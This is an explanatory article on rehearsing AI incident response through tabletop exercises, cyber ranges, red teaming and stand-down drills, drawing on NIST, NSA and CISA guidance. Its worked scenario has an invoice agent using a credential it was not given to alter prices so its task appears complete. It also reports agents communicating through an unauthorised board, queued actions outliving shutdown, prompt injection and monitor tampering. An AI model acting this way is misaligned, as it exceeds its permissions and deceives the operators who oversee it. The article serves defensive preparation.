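# Cyber ranges and red-team exercises as training for AI incident response

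## What AI incidents, cyber ranges and red-team exercises are

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) rehearse for emergencies in which someone attacks one of their AI systems or a system acts outside the limits they set for it. Staff may talk through an imagined emergency around a table, or fight a staged attack inside an isolated copy of a computer network, called a cyber range. They may also defend the network they normally work on against friendly attackers, called a red team. These exercises come from cybersecurity, where companies, governments and armed forces have long practised for intrusions, and have been applied to AI for only a few years. Organisations hope that practice will help teams notice trouble sooner and stop it faster. It is an open question whether it does so in real incidents or only in later exercises.

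### What counts as an AI incident

The term "AI incident" has no settled definition. Broadly, it means an event that calls for intervention and in which someone attacks an AI system, or the system fails or acts in a way that causes or threatens harm. A chatbot that gives every patient the wrong dose until someone switches it off would qualify, while a trivial error such as one wrong date would not. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set a similar condition in its first discussion exercise on AI, which according to SecurityWeek covered only incidents serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and require someone to step in.

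Much of the current vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which held a workshop on the topic in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented there, proposed sorting incidents by the part the AI plays. In an attack, the AI is the object. An adversary compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by stealing the model, corrupting its training data, or hiding commands in text the model will read (prompt injection). In an "AI-induced incident", the AI is the subject, and its use or failure causes harm even though nobody has broken its security. These incidents include misuse, such as a state running hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider, and malfunction, such as a system inventing facts or exploiting a flaw in how its task is scored.

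The control incident is a newer category that concerns agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own through software tools. In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the rules, controls or security measures the operator used to set the scope of the task or keep humans in charge of it. The breached rule may be implicit, so the operator need not have written down every prohibition. This official definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where nearly everyone else writes AI, because a recent executive order required it, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov.)

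"Uninstructed" is the most important word in the definition. It means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. If an agent reads a web page with hidden commands and follows them by mailing out a customer list, the agencies count that action as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. If there were no hidden commands and the agent mailed out the list because doing so helped it finish its task, that would be a control incident.

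The agencies compare this with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without being told to. But a control incident can also happen outside computer security, for example when an agent moves machinery or money without authority. It doesn't have to cause damage to anyone outside the organisation, whereas Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an AI-induced incident requires harm. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

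Sorting events by cause is awkward because the cause is often the last thing responders learn. In the first hour, the two mailed customer lists look the same, and somebody has to cut off the agent's access either way. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security vendor, makes the related complaint that the definition excludes prompt injection and that the guidance is aimed at the laboratories, with hardly anything for the outside organisations whose systems their agents got into. A vendor has an interest in saying so, but the agencies do name trainers and evaluators as their main audience and add only that the practices may also apply to those who deploy agents.

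NIST seems likely to keep the three kinds of incident apart. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, NIST is considering one part of its updated guidance for attacks on AI systems, a possible second part for misuse and malfunction, and a separate document for agents that exceed their task during training and evaluation. Some incidents fit none of these well. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, raised the case in which only the attacker uses AI, for example to write better phishing emails. This is an ordinary intrusion for the company whose employee clicks the link, but misuse for the company that supplied the model.

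### The stages of a response

NIST SP 800-61 is the standard American guide to handling incidents. Its 2012 edition presented incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. This suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a specialist team usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the lessons are needed before it ends. The new edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), therefore replaces this cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Lessons from all six feed back continuously.

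For control incidents, the three agencies built on this guide and named five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Nelson and colleagues include reporting in Respond, so making it a separate stage is a change of emphasis. National Law Review points out in its summary of the practices that reporting happens throughout the response.

For an AI agent, the stages are roughly as follows. To prepare, the operator restricts what the agent can reach, decides in advance how to react to defined situations, and builds a way to stop it quickly. Detection means monitoring the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the machine it runs on and the network, and planting decoys to catch an agent that exceeds its bounds. To respond, staff preserve the evidence, shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke every credential the agent obtained. Recovery means rebuilding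 from verified copies and checking, before anything restarts, that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident.

One item under recovery has no real counterpart in older guidance. Unlike a firewall, a model in training may learn from the way it is repaired. If the incident occurred during training, the repair must therefore not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make such behaviour harder to detect next time.

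### The timeline of an incident

Claims about "response time" can refer to quite different stretches of an incident, so it helps to fix them on one line.

```
first harmful        defender              harm can no            normal work
action               recognises it         longer continue        resumes
|--------------------|---------------------|----------------------|
   time to detect        time to contain       time to recover
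                     |-----------------------------|
                         time to notify            affected parties told
```

In an invented case, an agent begins copying customer records to an outside server at 02:00. An analyst recognises the problem at 05:00, and a colleague revokes the last working credential at 05:40. The company tells its customers at 17:00 and restores the service two days later. Time to detect was three hours. Counted from detection, time to contain was 40 minutes and time to notify was twelve hours. A manager could truthfully report a response time of 40 minutes, or of three hours and 40 minutes, or of two days, so the figure means little unless the manager also says which interval it covers.

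Investigators usually have to reconstruct the start of the timeline from logs, because nobody sees the first harmful action as it happens. Poor logs therefore make the time to detect unreliable. Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding, which requires less than ending the harmful activity altogether. They also note that defenders sometimes delay containment on purpose, steering an intruder into a sealed environment to gather evidence. They call the delay dangerous, but it means that a long time to contain is not always a sign of a slow team.

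Notification runs alongside containment and may finish before or after it. It also depends on who is to be told. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, separates the formal report to a designated authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Only the formal report has an obvious end point for measuring notification time. The FBI aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours and from hours to minutes, according to FedScoop's commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, which also describes delays after detection. In its hypothetical example, a faster alarm would not help, because the security team spots a stolen login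 promptly but the analyst does not know who may approve disabling the account, and the person responsible for the service first wants to hear more about the effect on operations.

### Why AI incidents are harder to handle

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, 2026), published in November, presents the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It warns that response life cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. The difficulties arise at different points in an incident.

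Tools that monitor networks, machines and logins may miss a prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised step by an agent, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of the discussion. An agent that misuses a permission it legitimately holds produces traffic much like that of an agent doing its job. Participants therefore asked for records of the model's reasoning as well as its connections.

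AI incidents differ most clearly from ordinary intrusions in how they are contained. The classic first step is to disconnect the infected machine, but an agent can act through many tools and connected services, and may carry on through the others after one host is taken off the network. The workshop's answer was to contain by authorisation, which means revoking the agent's credentials and permissions wherever they are valid. That works only if somebody knows where they are. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to catalogue every key, service account and delegated token an AI system holds, and to decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking production.

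Investigation is harder because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. An investigator who runs the agent again may see it work normally. The investigator then has to rely on what the operator recorded at the time, which is presumably why the October practices call for such extensive records, including model weights, intermediate checkpoints and the tool calls that the controls rejected. With a complete recording, staff can also replay the original actions against new controls without needing the model to repeat them.

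An organisation dealing with an AI incident often does not hold the technical records of it. Model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control those records and the means of repair, so workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments on evidence. MeriTalk noted a tension with privacy, because the prompts and outputs that investigators need may contain sensitive information.

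Participants also warned that agent failures and automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react. If so, part of the response has to be automatic. Human rehearsal will not speed up that part, but it might reveal that the automatic shutdown does not work.

All of this is the informed opinion of practitioners. The published accounts of the workshop do not compare how long AI incidents and ordinary intrusions take to contain. Saul's slides also offer a rival explanation that weakens the case for rehearsal. He wrote that teams that respond well are not faster, but did the governance work beforehand. He gave no data, but the explanation is worth considering because a good inventory of credentials could shorten an incident even for a team that had never held an exercise.

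### The exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a scenario as it unfolds, without touching any systems. At set moments, the organisers introduce planned pieces of news or evidence, called injects, such as a customer complaint, a log or a call from a journalist. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* is an example on a national scale, and its first session brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for the US intelligence agencies, offers a smaller exercise, a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. A tabletop can reveal that two departments each believed the other would call the regulator, but it cannot measure how long it takes to revoke a credential.

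In a drill, a team actually carries out a single response procedure, such as revoking an agent's credentials, restoring a backup or reaching the duty lawyer at night. This narrow scope is useful because the team learns whether the written procedure is correct and whether the people named in it still have the access it requires. The October practices include drills and simulations among the preparations for control incidents.

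A cyber range is an isolated copy of networks, systems and tools, used to carry out real attacks and responses. The name comes from the firing range, and the early history is largely military. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began work on a National Cyber Range in the late 2000s so that the armed forces could test cyber tools away from live networks. Civilian use is now routine, and CISA's *Incident Response Training* offers free range courses to government staff and contractors. In a typical exercise, a blue team defends, a red team or a program attacks, and a white team runs the scenario and keeps score. Participants have to find the evidence and type the commands, so the exercise can measure how long they take to act, rather than relying on what they say they would do. However, they act without the risk that a mistake will cut off service to paying customers.

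A red-team exercise is a staged attack that tests whether defenders notice and respond, commonly on their real network and often without warning the people on shift. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two assessments of critical infrastructure organisations that had very different results. At one, CISA's attackers broke into several workstations, extended their privileges across the domain and moved on to further systems, and the security staff never flagged them. At the other, staff caught and isolated the first intrusion. The red team had to continue as if the break-in had succeeded, and the defenders intercepted part of that activity too. Staff usually close an exercise with an after-action report, which records what happened and what is to change.

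AI red teaming differs from a red-team exercise, despite the similar name. Testers probe a model for harmful outputs or other risks within a fixed period, then deliver a list of what they found. In-Q-Tel's published cases include a deepfake detector and a pretrained language model. No defender is on duty, so the testers can't time a response. The two overlap in the October practices, where the agencies advise developers to red-team their control measures and the monitors on their agents. Such a test might only establish whether an alarm goes off, but it also rehearses incident response if somebody has to answer the alarm.

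## How exercises for AI incidents are designed and what they have found

### From a question to a list of repairs

Designing an exercise starts with choosing one decision or procedure to test, such as whether the night shift can cut off the invoice agent without calling the company that supplies the model. People can agree afterwards on the answer to a question that narrow, while "Are we ready for an AI incident?" is too broad to settle in an afternoon. For joint exercises between companies and government, the advice in FedScoop's commentary is to start from one essential service and a threat relevant to it. The security team and the service's owner then agree on what they expect to detect, which actions would contain the threat, and when to call in an outside partner. If they skip this step, one team may count an alert as a success while another requires investigation and containment.

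An organisation's own incident policy is a good source of questions for an exercise. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics that such a policy should address, including who makes decisions during an incident, how staff reproduce and verify a reported fault, and when to keep watching a misbehaving system rather than interrupt it. Brennen, who works for In-Q-Tel, also says every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and somebody has to decide what the system does in the meantime. An exercise can test such a plan, but checking whether one exists takes much less effort than running an exercise.

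The scenario for an AI incident exercise, meaning the story behind the test, need not include an attacker. According to Brennen, In-Q-Tel and a partner examined 169 AI incidents that became public between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional. That figure does not predict what a given company will face, because it predates today's AI agents and companies have reasons to keep break-ins out of the news. Security teams will still tend to write scenarios about intruders, because intruders are what they know best. RockCyber, a consultancy, makes a similar complaint in its *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) about response plans, which usually assume a person who steals a password and works through the network.

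Saul advises teams to write down how each AI system fails, including where a compromise could pass for normal behaviour. Each entry can become a scenario. In a self-check, SANS, which sells security training, asks whether a company's plan covers a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call and what the company owes its customers. It also asks whether the company has held a tabletop exercise with two or more serious incidents in the same week. Exercise writers have to decide the true cause of an incident and hide it from participants. If an agent acted without instructions, they should still include some evidence that points to an outside attacker, because a real team would have to consider one.

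Participants learn the story through injects, which arrive either at a fixed time or in response to what the players do, such as five minutes after they order a shutdown. Fixed injects make teams easier to compare, while conditional ones keep a quick team from receiving news of a problem it has already solved. If the first message announces that an agent is misusing a credential, the white team can no longer find out whether anyone would have noticed. Hints cause the same problem. The white team may have to give one to a group that is stuck, but it should log the hint because it affects every later response time.

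The players should be the people who would have authority in a real incident, or their deputies if the exercise is set at night or on a holiday. White-team members play everyone outside the company, such as the bank, the regulator and the model provider's support desk. An AI incident also requires people whom older response plans may leave out, especially someone who knows how the agent connects to its tools and someone with a working contact at the model provider. There is little written guidance on this. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), a framework of more than 20 pages, devotes less than a page each to its sections on the division of responsibilities between provider and customer and on team assessment and training.

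Before the exercise starts, the planners decide when it will end, usually at a fixed time or once the team meets agreed criteria. One named person must also be able to halt it early if the players have to respond to a real incident or if exercise activity reaches a live system. If the environment includes an AI agent, the halt must work without the agent's cooperation.

The debrief works best on the same day, while people remember what they knew at each point. Participants can write this down separately, then compare their notes with the white team's log. For example, an analyst may be sure of having warned the manager at ten o'clock, when the log shows only a message to a shared inbox. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to put incident investigations and after-action reports under counsel's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. This may mean that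 fewer engineers get to read the reports.

The last step is to assign repairs. In FedScoop's commentary, each delay or missing piece of information gets a specific correction and a person responsible for it, and the team then tests the correction against the same attacker behaviour. Without this retest, the organisation knows only that the correction was marked complete, not whether it works.

### What a range needs to hold an AI system

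A cyber range that contains an AI agent requires much more than a tabletop exercise, which needs only a room and some paper. Several of the range's parts are also hard to copy.

Designers first have to decide how to include the AI model. Many companies rent their model from a provider and have no copy to install. They can let the range call the provider's live service, which means the range is no longer fully isolated, or substitute a model they can run themselves, which may behave differently from the one they use. A third option is to replace the live model with a program that plays back a recorded series of agent actions. Playback gives every team the same incident, which a live model might not. But a recording can't adapt when defenders close one route unless the white team has prepared the next move. A live agent might find a route that nobody planned, but it might also behave properly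 throughout the exercise and leave the blue team with nothing to respond to.

The agent's tools and credentials should have the same structure as the real ones, with secrets that work only inside the range. Builders can use Saul's catalogue of keys, service accounts and delegated tokens as a list of what to include, and he also recommends mapping where data enters and leaves the system. The copy should keep the real system's faults, because the exercise is meant to find them. For example, if the real agent can read a folder with a forgotten password in it, the copy should have the same folder.

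Responders also need the logs they would have in a real incident, with the same gaps and delays. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar objects that the monitoring recommended in the October practices omits identity records, such as which permissions each account received and which token an agent used. He calls identity the layer through which a deployed agent acts. Without those records, a team probably could not practise revoking access. He also recommends relying on the logs of the system that receives an action, and treating the agent's account of itself as an unverified claim.

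Simulated outside services can supply such logs. For example, the agent can send payments to a mock bank or emails to a mock supplier mailbox, and the white team can check the records of what arrived to see whether the harmful activity stopped.

Finally, the builders must test the isolation before they load an agent and again after each configuration change. TechRadar reports that test machines at Anthropic were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Trying to reach an outside address from each machine would probably have revealed the connection, but a network diagram would not. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to design controls that assume agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They also limit the use of AI systems as red-teamers to cases where an out-of-scope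 action could not harm critical systems.

Commercial ranges for AI have begun to appear. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* (2026) describes a product that recreates a company's network with licensed tools, background traffic and a library of automated attacks. Customers can attack their own AI agents there or compare the agents with human security staff. The range therefore mainly tests whether an agent is fit for a job, and only indirectly whether people could stop the agent. The announcement contains the vendor's claims but no results.

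### A worked scenario

The company, times and outcome in this example are invented. A wholesaler uses an AI agent to match suppliers' invoices with deliveries and draft a query when they don't match. The agent has no permission to change supplier records, but a nightly maintenance script does, and the script's credential is stored in a shared folder that the agent can read. The agent finds the credential and uses it to change the agreed prices so that the mismatches disappear. Nobody told it to do this and no attacker is involved, so it is a control incident. The players don't know that, and the exercise's writers have put an odd-looking supplier email in the agent's inbox so that a hidden command remains a plausible explanation.

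The exercise tests whether the company can take away all the agent's access, including access it didn't know the agent had. The planners and the head of accounts agree on two criteria: no price may change after the team declares the agent contained, and correct payments must go out on time. The exercise runs on a cyber range, with a program playing the agent, and ends at 11:15.

| Time | Inject | Who must act | What the white team records |
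|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent signs in with the maintenance credential and changes three prices. No alarm sounds. | The analyst on duty, if anyone is reading the sign-in log | The start of the harmful activity, and when anyone first opens the log entry |
| 09:20 | An automatic alert reports daytime use of a credential that normally works at night. | The analyst | When the analyst opens the alert, and when the analyst recognises the user as the agent |
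| 09:35 | A clerk rings the help desk. A supplier's price has changed and nobody in accounts changed it. | The help desk | Whether the message reaches the analyst, and what it has lost on the way |
| 09:50 | The head of accounts objects to a shutdown, because the day's payments leave at 11:00. | The incident lead | Who decides, on what authority, and what information that person waits for |
| Five minutes after the order to stop | The dashboard shows the agent as stopped. The supplier database logs another price change. | The engineer who runs the agent platform | When the last change arrives, and when the last credential stops working |
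| 10:25 | The model's host will release its logs only to a named contact, and it deletes them after 24 hours. | The legal team and the supplier manager | Whether a named contact exists, and when a valid request goes out |
| 10:40 | The bank confirms receipt of the payment file. Four payments use changed prices. | The treasurer | Whether the treasurer withdraws those four, the whole file or nothing |
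| 10:55 | A supplier asks whether someone has tampered with its account. | Communications and legal staff | When the first accurate reply goes out, and whether the evidence supports it |

The fifth inject matters most. Before the stop order, the agent queued further changes, which a separate process carries out with the maintenance credential. Suppose the analyst recognises the agent at 09:40 and the team declares it contained at 10:03, when the dashboard changes. The price change a few minutes later shows that it was not contained. The engineer finds the queue, clears it and revokes the maintenance credential at 10:21. Containment took 41 minutes according to the white team's log, rather than the 23 the team would have reported. The first criterion is not met, and the fairly obvious fix is to remove the credential from the shared folder and add queued work to the shutdown procedure.

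The planners could run the same scenario as a tabletop exercise in the same two hours, with each inject on a card. Players would discuss authority and suppliers much as they do on the range. The fifth inject would be much less useful, because players would say "we revoke its credentials" without discovering which credentials they had forgotten. Detection times measured on the range are not very reliable, however, because people who know when an exercise starts read their alerts more carefully than usual.

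### The stand-down drill

A stand-down drill looks for faults like the queue in this example. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines the drill as a check that an agent told to stand down can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. An agent can meet only one of these conditions. It may sit idle with a valid credential, able to resume if something triggers it, or it may lose its credential while a task it handed to another program continues.

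The most detailed procedure is in Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, written for network operators. An authorised employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, such as sending a notification to a vendor and updating an account, both of which wait in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Somebody else then checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky would give the agent a credential that expires at a set time and revoke it before then, so that nobody mistakes an expiry for a successful revocation. In a second test, the agent has to summarise a document that contains a planted instruction, such as forwarding records to a strange address. The agent should treat the instruction as text and not act on it.

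Shutting down an agent may come too late to stop some of its actions. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes a hypothetical case in which staff shut down an agent after it has sent a payment instruction to another system. They then have to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The article also cites August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the link between agents and the infrastructure running their models, as well as end the agents' processes. A drill that covers only ending those processes would not test whether staff can trace instructions already sent or cut the agent's other connections.

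Agents that work together need a joint drill. Homeland Security News Wire reported that in the July incident at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board. It concluded that testing agents one at a time can miss what they accomplish together. For a stand-down drill, this means telling one agent to stop while others are running and checking whether any of them takes over its work.

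Exercises can also test how the organisation works without the agent. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on defence, proposes that a programme should demonstrate under stress that operators can revoke authority across all delegated processes, that independent records confirm they have done so, and that essential work continues without the AI. The third is easy to forget, but an incident lead who has never seen the accounts department manage without its agent has good reason to hesitate before revoking its authority. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, an executive of the security company Illumio warns that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt workflows overnight.

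All of this comes from opinion and trade articles, none of which reports the results of an actual stand-down drill. A test agent with harmless tasks also has little reason to evade a shutdown, so the drill mostly tests whether the shutdown reaches queues, tokens and delegated processes. Red-teaming would have to test whether the controls hold against an agent that tries to work around them.

### Federal advice and legal duties

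The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover rehearsal in a single sentence, which tells organisations to run drills and simulations to prepare for control incidents and for the related detection, response, recovery and reporting measures. It sets no frequency, scenario or pass mark, so a company that talks through one incident a year could claim to follow it. Two neighbouring recommendations are more useful for planning exercises. The first is a control policy that lays out the intended response to defined scenarios, with automatic enforcement, which planners can use as a script. The second is a set of indicators and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, which they can use to decide when a player should have raised the alarm.

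The agencies are more specific about technical controls, which they say operators should red-team with both humans and AI systems before use. Monitors need the same testing. According to National Law Review, operators should treat the model outputs that a monitor reads as possible attacks on the monitor, and make sure that agents cannot interfere with monitoring or logs. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity by an agent. This suggests a simple drill in which the white team switches off a monitor without warning and checks whether anything pauses.

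After an incident, operators should run further tests before they restart an agent. They should replay the incident against the stronger controls and confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work. These tests are in effect a small exercise with an unusually realistic scenario. Operators should also record the decision to resume and the remaining risk.

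More detailed guidance may follow. Participants in NIST's May workshop discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST is also setting up a community of interest on AI incidents, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* lists tabletop exercises as one way the group might identify gaps.

No law aimed at developers of advanced AI appears to require them to rehearse incident response. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers security testing and serious incident reporting but doesn't appear to require response exercises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to report such incidents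 to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has broadly similar requirements. Neither state law appears to mention drills, but SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer that promised drills in its framework would have to hold them. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that risk catastrophic damage, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for controlling agents. Neither had become law when ITPro described them in the autumn of 2026. The October practices are also voluntary, but lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which could give companies a reason to hold drills and keep the records.

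### The exercises organisations have held

Nearly all the AI exercises that organisations have described publicly are discussions. The organisers of the four below varied widely in how much they disclosed about participants and results, and none reported a response time.

In June 2024, CISA held a four-hour tabletop exercise, the US government's first on AI with private companies. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Departments of Defense and Justice, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and several start-ups that sell AI security. According to CISA, they worked through an incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised the protocols their organisations would use to share information and cooperate. A second exercise later that year brought in international participants and operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their systems.

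According to CISA, the first exercise gathered material for a playbook on how government and companies should cooperate in AI security incidents, and the second tested a draft of it. Tabletop exercises suit this work because a draft procedure is easy to change. CISA published the playbook in January 2025 and has released the scenarios so that others can repeat the exercises. It is harder to tell what the participants got wrong, because CISA's public descriptions give the aims of the exercises, and the press release on the first is mostly praise from companies that took part. These sources show that the exercises produced a playbook, but not whether using it makes responses faster.

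Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, ran seven two-hour games about a national crisis, which it describes in *Infinite Potential*. The games are part of its "Day After AGI" series. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers played the senior members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, China runs an online influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI, job losses and safety, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Note-takers filled in a standard template at every game, and the researchers looked for recurring themes.

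The finding most relevant to response time is that players struggled with attribution (establishing who is behind an attack) and with choosing a response quickly enough to be useful, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage had blurred together. They also found that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends playbooks for incident response and partnerships with AI developers before a crisis. These findings come from role-players, some of them students, who had two hours for a crisis that would last weeks. The difficulty seems real, but the games can't be used to estimate how many days an actual council would need, and they didn't test whether players improve with practice.

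In-Q-Tel's 60-minute role-play is smaller and closer to an ordinary workplace. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are relying on it to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is genuine. With no intruder to expel or credential to revoke, the players have to decide whether to keep using the tool, whom to tell, and how much to say before they understand the fault. Security exercises rarely rehearse such decisions, which may be the more common kind, by Brennen's count of past incidents. Brennen presents the role-play as an argument for preparing early and doesn't report the number of participants or any findings.

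AI developers also hold exercises but disclose little about them. In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company conducts preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which cites a report by Axios. The wording suggests tabletop exercises. The spokesperson added that OpenAI does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*.

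Axios also reported that leaders of several AI companies had been privately preparing for a large cyberattack on banks, internet connections, electricity or water, perhaps by agents that had escaped a test. Much of that planning reportedly concerned what to tell Congress before angry legislators wrote new rules. Rehearsing a briefing to Congress may be prudent, but it prepares companies for the political aftermath and would not help an engineer revoke a credential during an attack. OpenAI has not disclosed how its own exercises are split between technical and political response, who takes part, or what they have led the company to change.

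## What the exercises measure

Exercises produce four kinds of measurements. Outcome measures record what happened, such as whether the team noticed the attack and whether customers could still use the service. Timings record how long each step took. Measures of decision quality record whether the team found every affected machine, isolated the right one, and saved the evidence before wiping anything. Self-reports usually record how confident participants feel and whether they found the exercise worthwhile.

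A team can do well on one group of measures and badly on another. Suppose the wholesaler with the invoice agent had cut its whole accounts department off the network two minutes after the first alert. Its time to contain would be excellent, and the team might be pleased with its performance, but suppliers would go unpaid and nobody would know which credential the agent had used.

Self-report is the easiest of the four to collect, and much of what people believe about exercises comes from it. Maennel (2017) noted in a master's thesis, *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises*, that what was known about participants' learning came mainly from their own accounts, and that nobody had proved the exercises effective. In a 2022 survey at Locked Shields, NATO's large annual cyber defence exercise, 93% of respondents said they would recommend it to a colleague, although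 only about one in ten blue-team members replied. That answer is useful to an organiser who wants people to come back, but a team can enjoy an exercise and be no faster afterwards. Self-report is more useful for explaining a result, for example when three people each say they thought somebody else was in charge.

### How two large exercises keep score

Defence Cyber Marvel, the UK Ministry of Defence's main cyber exercise, mostly measures outcomes. Garside writes in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* that in February 2026 the white team scored teams on system availability, attack detection, incident reporting and system restoration. His company supplied the defenders' security software, and he does not give the weight of each part. The weights matter because a team that disconnects a server to protect it loses availability points but may gain points elsewhere. The scoring rules for each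 part matter too, since a detection score that counts attacks noticed at any time would rank teams differently from one that rewards early alarms.

The organisers also weakened the defenders' software by switching off its ability to block attacks and its checks for malicious code in memory, since those checks would have found most of the attackers' implants. Blue teams could use the full product only towards the end, after the red teams had a strong foothold. This is sensible for training, because staff have nothing to practise if the software stops every attack. But detection scores from the exercise don't show how often the same people would catch an attack at work.

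The organisers of Locked Shields have published much more about their scoring. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022), written by people who helped to run the exercise, explains that each defending team starts with a budget of points. A program checks the team's services at short intervals, such as every two minutes, and deducts points for those that fail. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2020) describes this program, which its developers had been improving since 2014. White-team members also play office workers, who open a support ticket when something doesn't work. The longer the ticket stays open, the more points the defending team loses. These human checks catch teams that satisfy the program with a dummy service that real users can't use.

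At Locked Shields, uptime carries as many points in total as defence against attacks. The organisers chose equal weights so that teams would not simply take systems offline to protect them. Attackers usually don't try to knock out services until the final stages, so when a team loses uptime, the cause is usually its own overprotective measures.

Since 2021 the organisers have scored downtime on an S-shaped curve instead of deducting a fixed amount per minute, on the theory that users hardly mind a short outage, then lose patience quickly, and finally stop caring whether a service works 5% or 10% of the time. They acknowledge that more research is needed to establish whether real users behave this way. Readers need to know the curve to convert a team's uptime score into minutes of lost service.

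The total score doesn't show how a team did on each part of the exercise. *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, a master's thesis (Tammsoo, 2026), gives the official 2024 scores for four of the 18 blue teams. The table below shows three parts of each team's score and the total. The attack column adds up the penalties for attacks on client machines, networks and websites.

| Team | Points lost to attacks | Availability | Legal tasks | Total |
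|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 6,361 | 16,368 | 9,511 | 54,003 |
| H | 9,610 | 14,908 | 14,505 | 55,069 |
| J | 4,291 | 15,634 | 12,158 | 62,527 |
| P | 4,658 | 16,463 | 14,478 | 63,053 |
| Average of all 18 | 8,938 | 15,420 | 12,226 | 54,246 |

Team F lost a third fewer points to attackers than team H and kept its services up for longer, yet finished behind it. The largest reason was that H's lawyers earned about 5,000 points more than F's. The totals would therefore mislead anyone judging which team was better at stopping intruders. The teams also had different goals. J aimed to win, while H wanted to give as many people as possible some experience of the exercise and had the highest share of newcomers among the four. H's heavy losses to attackers may have been acceptable given that goal.

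None of the twelve categories in the 2024 scores measures time to detect or time to contain. Speed affects the total indirectly, through uptime and open tickets, but readers can't calculate either time from the published points.

### What predicts a high score

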